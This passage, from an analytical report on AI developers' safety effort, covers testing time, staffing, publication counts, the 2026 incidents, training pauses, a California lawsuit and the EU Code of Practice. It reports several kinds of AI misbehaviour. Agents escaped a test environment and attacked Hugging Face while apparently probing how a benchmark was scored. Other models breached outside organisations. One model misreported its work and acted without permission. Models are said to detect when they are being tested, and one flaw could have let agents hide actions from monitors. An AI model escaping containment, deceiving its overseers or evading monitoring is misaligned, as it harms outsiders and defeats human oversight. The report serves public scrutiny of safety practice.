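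Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, keeping the public promise depended in practice on how well Sutskever got on with Altman.

The promise was also vague. One of the sources said that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. More importantly, it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date". Epoch estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered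 but not yet received, which would raise that percentage. Still, OpenAI could probably have kept its promise in full while devoting a fairly small part of its compute to the problem by 2025.

The promise also never covered testing models before release. OpenAI described the team's research as additional to its work on current products and on risks such as economic disruption and overreliance. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Closing the team may therefore have moved some effort towards pre-release testing, but neither of them gave a figure to check this against.

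OpenAI's non-profit foundation has since committed a larger sum, $25 billion, to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Its plans include support for independent testing, industry standards and safety research, but it has not said how much each will get. The commitment also doesn't show how the company divides its own staff and chips, because the money is the foundation's.

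### People

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its survey asked how many full-time technical staff worked in teams devoted mainly to safety research. Five companies responded, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and those people work on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against users who try to get round the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or areas of research without giving headcounts.

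OpenAI's list of safety work has eight entries, including research on reading a model's internal workings, on overseeing models and on automating safety research. Three are plainly about finding out what models can do or tend to do: Preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. None of the eight is about employment, institutions or the long-term welfare of users. That may be partly because the institute asked about technical teams. *GPTs are GPTs*, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote, studied effects on work, but a count of technical safety staff might leave those researchers out.

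Departures have received far more attention than headcounts. When the Superalignment team closed, Kahn reported that at least six other safety researchers had recently left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman. The two groups probably overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

A list of departures also leaves out everyone who joined. If ten safety researchers leave and thirty join, a newspaper can easily find the ten, who may want to explain why they left. Epoch now archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements every day, so researchers could check how often each company advertises for testers. But a company may advertise a post for months without filling it, and it can move staff into safety work without advertising.

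The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not return the survey. A missing response is weak evidence about a company's staff, but xAI also scored low for treating risks in Stelling and colleagues' study, and together these give some reason for concern.

Even if every company published a headcount of its safety staff, the count would mix people who build safeguards with people who look for dangers, and it would leave out ordinary engineers who spend a week before a launch checking test results. To learn how much work goes into testing a model, an outsider would need to know how many hours people on all teams spent on it. None of the five companies was asked for this figure.

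### Publications

Research papers are public, so some people have counted those instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With an OpenAI model's help, the researchers picked out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subjects. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so if OpenAI employed two of a paper's four authors, it was credited with half a paper.

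By this count, 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and testing. Universities had come to do almost all the research on bias.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in real use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. These words appeared in about 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Only six company papers studied behavioural subjects such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame this on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extreme risks from the models themselves.

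Reuel and colleagues also found that social effects received little attention in developers' own reports. But Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where developers describe much of their pre-deployment testing. Their count could therefore omit a test that occupied a dozen people for a month, yet include a short theoretical paper. Their keyword search can also miss a paper that uses different terms for the social effect it studies.

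*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is a smaller count of later work. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke gave the titles to a Google model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then classed each title as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

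Finke was surprised, since Anthropic is widely thought to care most about safety, and he suggested that its reputation dated from 2023. He also warned that the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Commenters on his cross-post of the study soon found a more basic problem, which was that he had not searched the separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence of how it develops its main models.

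The most serious objection came from a commenter who pointed out that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. A company might complete 100 projects on capabilities and 20 on safety in a year, but publish only five of the capability projects and 15 of the safety ones. Three-quarters of its publications would then be about safety, although safety made up only a sixth of its projects. If it started publishing 15 capability projects a year to attract customers, safety's share of publications would drop to half, even though the work inside the company hadn't changed.

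Secrecy can distort the trend at DeepMind too. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reports that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. The share of safety papers could therefore rise because DeepMind is doing more safety research or because it is withholding more of its other research. Finke himself said that his study was accurate, but that what it measured had a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know.

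### Time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but days, sometimes less than a week, for newer models. The Decoder names the reasoning model o3 as one of the newer models. "It's reckless," one tester said. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of nearly finished models.

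Other testers began making the same complaint as models became more capable. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they now had far less time to test before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table lists these reports alongside figures from the companies.

| Model or period | Source | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
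| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI | 8 months | Safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Financial Times, via City AM | 6 months | Safety testing |
| Newer OpenAI models, 2025 | Financial Times, via City AM | Days, sometimes under a week | Time given to safety testers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Anthropic | 24 hours | Review before wide use by staff |
| Models current in spring 2026, two companies | Future of Life Institute | More than 2 weeks | Longest continuous access for any one outside tester |
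| Several developers, July 2026 | Axios | Days instead of weeks | Access for some outside testers |

These figures measure different things. OpenAI spent part of its eight months on GPT-4 changing the model, so comparing them with testers' few days of access exaggerates the fall in testing time. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came more than a month before the public announcement, and testing continued in between. The companies' answer of more than two weeks is also compatible with the complaints to Axios, because it describes the tester given the most time at each company, and a developer can give one organisation three weeks and another three days.

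Several people independently describe a sharp reduction, though, and OpenAI's reply, as City AM reports it, didn't dispute the shorter time. It is therefore fairly clear that the time fell, but not by how much.

### What testers can do with their time

A week of unlimited access may be more useful to outside testers than a month of restricted access. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that outside testers could send more requests than ordinary customers but still faced a limit. Testers told Axios that several organisations often have to share one connection and quickly use up its request allowance.

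A tester who needs 10 million answers from a model that accepts 1,000 requests a minute would finish in a week if no one else were using the connection. If five organisations with the same workload share it equally, each needs five weeks. A developer could truthfully announce that it gave five organisations two weeks each, though each would have completed less than half of its tests.

The companies also differ in which version of a model they give outside testers. OpenAI and Meta gave at least one tester a "helpful only" version, which is not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's testers used a model that still had this training, but the company switched off the filters that affected each tester's subject. Testers without a "helpful only" version may spend much of a short testing period trying to get past refusals.

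Harder tests are becoming more expensive. Many models now score near the maximum on routine hacking tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked for a more difficult version in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, outbidding the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised this with a developer, it suggested that the model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

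Canal would have to pay between $1 million and $2 million for twenty flaws, the number OpenAI collected for its own test of Astra. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. The expense is a serious obstacle for a small testing company but trivial for a large developer, so whether a test exists can depend on who pays for it. Even a wealthy developer might reasonably hesitate to buy secret flaws, because buying them encourages people to sell them.

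Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributes the short visits, limited access and expense to outside testers' need to stay on good terms with developers, who let them test unreleased models voluntarily. A tester who complains loudly about having only three days may be refused access next time.

### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times deserves fair consideration, because much of the work can go faster. With enough chips, a thousand simulated conversations take little longer than one. OpenAI now uses simulated users, like those Anthropic recommends, as a standard part of its tests on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In 2023, people would have had to conduct many of these tests themselves.

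Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's testing has remained broad. In 2026, more than a year after the newspaper's report, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with many outside organisations. But they gave it only a C+, and the grade reflects what a company tests and discloses more than how long anyone had to think about the results.

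Automation can speed up only the part of the work that software is able to do. If people need h weeks for their part, and the rest would take a weeks by hand but runs s times faster with software, then the whole takes:

T = h + a/s

If 10 weeks of a 26-week programme require people, and software makes the other 16 weeks of work ten times faster, the programme takes 11.6 weeks. If software makes that work a hundred times faster, the programme still takes 10.2 weeks. To finish in one week, the developer has to employ many more people in parallel, start earlier, or leave out most of the human work.

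More staff can help with some of this work, such as reading transcripts or trying to trick a model, but they can't shorten an uplift trial like the one Anthropic supported in biology.

Automated tests also send many more requests than a human tester would, so they reach access limits sooner. Chan also told Axios that models are cheating more and getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. If a model can recognise the tests, running more of them may produce more of the same misleading results.

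Some slow tests have disappeared from particular releases. One way to find out how dangerous a model could become is to train it further on a dangerous task, such as planning cyberattacks, and then test it. OpenAI told the institute that it had not done this for GPT-5.5, a model from the first half of 2026. It argued that testing a "helpful only" version was enough because OpenAI keeps the model on its own computers, where users can't retrain it freely. It did do this training for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The distinction is reasonable, and it shows that a developer doesn't always skip a test out of haste. But OpenAI left out the test for GPT-5.5 because it decided the test was unnecessary, not because faster software had replaced it.

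Testing nearly finished models also saves time, but the final version may behave differently. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, and that its public summary hadn't mentioned them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they released the same version they tested. Even a small change can alter a model's behaviour, as OpenAI discovered when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

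Starting outside tests earlier seems more promising than fitting them all into the last few days before release. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the versions it was considering for release. A tester who has spent a month with early checkpoints can prepare tests, find weak points and use a short final round to check what has changed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models while developers are still training them, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm inside the company well before any customer uses it. On that view, the outside testing of GPT-5.5 was late, since it finished only after many teams inside OpenAI had access to the model for normal use.

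Automation speeds up the building of models too. Epoch finds that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If each model requires the ten weeks of human work in the example above, a company that releases three models a year needs 30 weeks of a testing team's time, and a company that releases eight needs 80, more than one team has in a year. Outside testers have the same problem with several companies at once. According to OpenAI, METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity and was prioritizing a longer joint project on the risks of automated AI research and loss of control.

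## What the testing incidents and pauses of 2026 changed

METR was already interested in what happens inside AI developers before the incidents of 2026. In January 2025, it argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests before release come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Safety tests before sale make sense for cars and toys because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. The same approach suits AI if most of the harm comes from malicious customers or wide use. But a powerful model can also endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue harmful aims of its own during training or internal use.

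A company can withdraw a model from its customers or tell its staff to stop using it, but thieves can still take the model for as long as the company keeps a copy without strong security. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, so that they didn't build models they couldn't handle safely, and to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest. It also wanted closer monitoring inside companies and more openness about unreleased models. METR still considered tests before release necessary, but thought developers neglected these other measures much more.

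### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, for about two and a half days. According to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. If developers tested only models they were about to release, nobody would have tested the prototype.

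METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark scored their work, and no outside criminal had told them to attack anyone.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Claude Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. By mid-August every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

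These incidents complicate the choice between building a model and testing it, because OpenAI's agents caused the damage during a capability evaluation. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. But testers often switch such safeguards off and then need other protection, such as a secure test environment and someone monitoring the agents.

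The one-firm model of testing did not include harm from the tests themselves. If each week of testing carried a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident (invented values, like the others in that model), this would add an expected $10 million to the $50 million weekly cost of delay. A firm that would pay for all the harm would then test for about 6 weeks instead of 7, and the chance of harm after release would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 percent. Better containment would make longer testing worthwhile again, so a developer that wants more testing also has to pay for safer places to do it.

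### What developers stopped, and for how long

Most of the work developers then interrupted was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table lists the main interruptions and delays.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped, delayed or moved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Running frontier models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately |
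| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted it on 28 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Development and release of GPT-6 Astra | Released it on 3 September |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Kept the RL environments paused for several weeks |
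| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still described it as held back on 18 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model, which it moved from November to January, and more than 100 staff, whom it moved to safety projects | Plans to begin pre-training in January 2027 |

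OpenAI had separate reasons for several of these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's release because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The pause in September followed a new incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

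Internal tests revealed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further, so it may recover much of what it spent.

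Both of OpenAI's general training pauses have ended. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, then fixed the weaknesses the agents found. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

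The search turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one, so the developer's work on its own test security also protected people who had no part in that work.

There is less independent evidence that OpenAI's systems are now secure. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified the repairs. By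 then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### What the response cost

Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the attack. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. Delays to research probably cost OpenAI far more, but the company has published no figure for them. It said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

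Monitoring requires continuing resources. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not previously monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Those systems alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

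OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models. A developer that spends $500 million running models in monitored research would therefore spend about $100 million more on monitoring. The compute used for monitoring grows with the amount of monitored activity, unlike the fixed amount that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team. It is also harder to postpone, because OpenAI's rules don't allow the research to proceed without monitoring.

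As part of its response, Anthropic announced in November that it was moving more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already transferred (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The new group came from the teams that work on RL, pre-training and running models, which *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes as the teams that push the frontier forward. These transfers took people off capability work, whereas a company that hires from outside can add safety staff without doing so.

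Outsiders can't calculate how much the balance changed without knowing how many people remain on those teams, and the transfer could be temporary. But the people who moved had plenty to do. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones.

Most of this effort goes into stopping models from escaping, misbehaving or being stolen, rather than predicting how a release will affect society.

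### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, much earlier than they produce a system card. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to match because new complexities emerge each time models become more capable.

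The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would remove tasks that reward a model for cheating and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They would track whether a model can tell it is being tested, and set limits in advance that would block further progress. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

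A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Engineers could gather evidence from early checkpoints and update the case as training continues. But they would still have to predict whether a safeguard that works against today's checkpoint will work against next month's, and a sudden gain in ability could prove them wrong.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, so a training run could meet all of them and still produce a model that does harm once people use it. OpenAI also set the guidelines itself and can revise them. Thezvi doubted they would be sufficient but thought a developer that fully implemented them would be far ahead of current practice.

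By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It said the new requirements slow its releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore both writes the safety case and judges whether it is good enough. Outsiders with the same access as employees could check the safety case, and Amodei wants the law to require this kind of outside check.

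### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a company culture of putting growth and rapid development before safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

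Bonta also argues that the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions, but tested them without their usual protections in a flawed environment. He alleges that oversight also failed because, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

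No court has ruled on the three allegations, and the evidence for them differs. The oversight claim has the most public evidence, because OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring did not cover every run. On foreseeability, METR had warned about misbehaving agents 18 months earlier, and OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These general warnings don't prove that OpenAI should have expected this attack, so the alleged signs from the preceding weeks may matter more.

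A company's priorities are the hardest thing to establish from outside. It could spend heavily on safety and still make a bad mistake, or spend very little and be lucky. Evidence would have to come from decisions, such as whether managers refused a request for more monitoring because it would delay training. OpenAI's published accounts don't show how it made such choices, but if the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal documents that do.

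The complaint also includes OpenAI's admission to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure would be easier to interpret with the number of tests and the severity of each case, since 80 failures in 10,000 tests would suggest a much worse problem than 80 minor ones in 10 million. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about the incidents.

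The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more, such as one for each customer the company misled. Even so, an order restricting testing or training would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

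OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. He also told CBS News that OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general.

This reply partly answers the claim about culture, because companies with different cultures have had similar incidents. It is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, since a misleading statement is still misleading if competitors have the same problem. The incidents may also share a cause, such as competitive pressure to test powerful models before companies can contain them.

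### Why the effort moved

One explanation is that developers put more effort into testing and containment only after a failure has hurt somebody. The order of events in the summer supports this. METR had recommended better internal monitoring in January 2025, but OpenAI extended its monitoring to all the runs described above only after the attack. OpenAI was also already under pressure when it announced its first training pause. Two weeks earlier, 15 states had demanded answers from the company and urged it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

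But harm to outsiders can't explain all of these decisions. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, months before the public heard about any of these incidents. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results, under a framework it had first published in 2023. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the model's faults could affect any customer. The attack may have made managers more cautious in the later cases, but the tests gave them specific reasons to act.

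Another explanation is that developers sometimes choose safety even when it costs them money. Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence for this. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead.

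OpenAI's decisions are weaker evidence of such a choice. Its framework required it to delay Astra, which still came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. At the launch, the company's president suggested that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The two general training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution by late September, when a public interest law group sued it over the attack, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

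Commercial interest could also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A business would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did. Altman said the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also had a recent model to offer, since the existing Astra had been on sale for less than a month.

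Neither explanation fully fits Anthropic's behaviour over the year. In February it dropped its promise to pause, partly because of its competitors. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had halted some of its own tests and training. In November it delayed its next model, though no promise obliged it to.

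Anthropic's commercial position may have made that easier. In September, thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear lead among the most capable models and was in a position to hold back its next one. A company that had fallen behind might have chosen differently, even with the same safety concerns.

The incidents probably strengthened the case for precautions. After July, developers had reason to believe that accidents were more likely and that they would pay for more of the damage. In the one-firm model, both changes make precautions more worthwhile, even for a firm that cares only about profit. How long a developer could delay a release still depended on its rivals and on what it already had to sell. Neither the incidents nor the market explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, so the judgement of the people in charge must also have mattered.

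Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent further incidents. If Anthropic's security work is unfinished in January, the company will have to delay its model again or begin training without meeting the standard it gave as its reason for waiting.

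## What laws and outside evaluators require of developers

Outsiders who want to check how a developer handles its models can already rely on some law. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks those models create. This duty is broad, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out a procedure for meeting it. Companies can sign the Code or show compliance another way, but signing doesn't prove that a company has complied.

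The procedure applies to "systemic risk", which means risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Alexander Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the full text.

### The European Code as a procedure

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a developer that has signed needs a framework that sorts each risk into tiers, usually by capability, and describes the safeguards for each tier. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For instance, it might estimate a 60 percent chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks within nine months. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. It may also draw on forecasts made with other developers.

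These forecasts cover only the risk tiers. In 2023, OpenAI's forecasters had the harder task of predicting how the rest of the industry would react to a release.

During development, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance (Measure 1.2), such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people get access. Automated tests are enough at this stage. If the results are worrying, the developer must look more closely. Either way, it must finish a full assessment before release.

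That assessment starts with a list of risks. Every signatory must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public mental health, economic security or democratic processes. They then write scenarios for each listed risk (Measure 2.2), in whatever number and detail are "appropriate".

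Next, the developer gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as incident records, market studies and interviews with ordinary people about how AI models affect them. The rest comes from evaluations of the model (Measure 3.2), which can use methods such as uplift trials and simulations. The evaluations must include open-ended testing because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected behaviour.

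Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, requires developers to work out how each risk could unfold, using "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but neither the glossary nor the measure names a method. One developer could argue that the six-step method of Murray and colleagues qualifies, while another could argue that it doesn't, because the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. An advantage of the open wording is that better methods become compulsory without a rewrite of the Code. Developers have a lot of room to choose until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, decides which methods qualify.

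Developers have similar freedom when they estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). They can give a number, place the risk on a grid, or use a word such as "moderate". In the earlier worked example, the total damage depended on how attackers and defenders reacted, and "moderate" could describe both the lowest and the highest total. A developer that reports only the word doesn't have to tell the regulator which reactions it expects.

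Finally, the developer decides whether to proceed (Measure 4.2). It may do so only if the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its own framework, with a safety margin in case tests are misleading or safeguards fail. Otherwise it has to withhold the model, restrict it or strengthen its safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The developer normally sends the AI Office a report by the day of release, and updates it at least every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable and has changed. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument for safety would no longer hold, which is close to writing down a prediction and what would disprove it. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must revise the report.

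### Time, staff and compute

Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's senior management must make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money, information and compute. No minimum applies to any of these, so a developer could claim to comply whether it gives safety 2 percent or 20 percent of its research compute. Williams and Freund's proposal for a guaranteed level of staff or investment would be much easier to check.

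Appendix 3 is more specific about evaluations. It gives at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, though not as a strict minimum. Some testers told Axios they had only days. At that 20-day rate, a developer that released a frontier model every month would need 240 business days of testing a year, close to a full working year for one team.

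The testers also need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineers to fix software faults that could make a model look weaker than it is. The appendix lists examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's scenarios, so a developer that considers only unskilled attackers can meet this requirement with weaker testing.

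Developers must give outside evaluators adequate time and resources too. A developer needs outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. This second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work and even METR has lacked the capacity to test every model.

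Each report to the AI Office must describe the access and resources that the developer gave its testers. The AI Office could use these descriptions to compare how much companies put into evaluation, which outsiders can't do from what companies publish. But the developer has to publish only a summary, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### What the Commission can enforce

These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before these powers began, contains detailed arrangements for some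 of the Commission's proceedings under the Act.

A recall would threaten a developer much more than a bad review, but it comes after release, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model beforehand. If the AI Office agrees, a developer acting in good faith can deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

An early dispute may arise over clauses like OpenAI's that let a company adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival. The AI Office discussed such clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office wants developers to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Such a clause is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which requires a signatory to find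 the risks of its own model acceptable, because a competitor's release of a less safe model doesn't reduce those risks.

### American laws and the White House Accord

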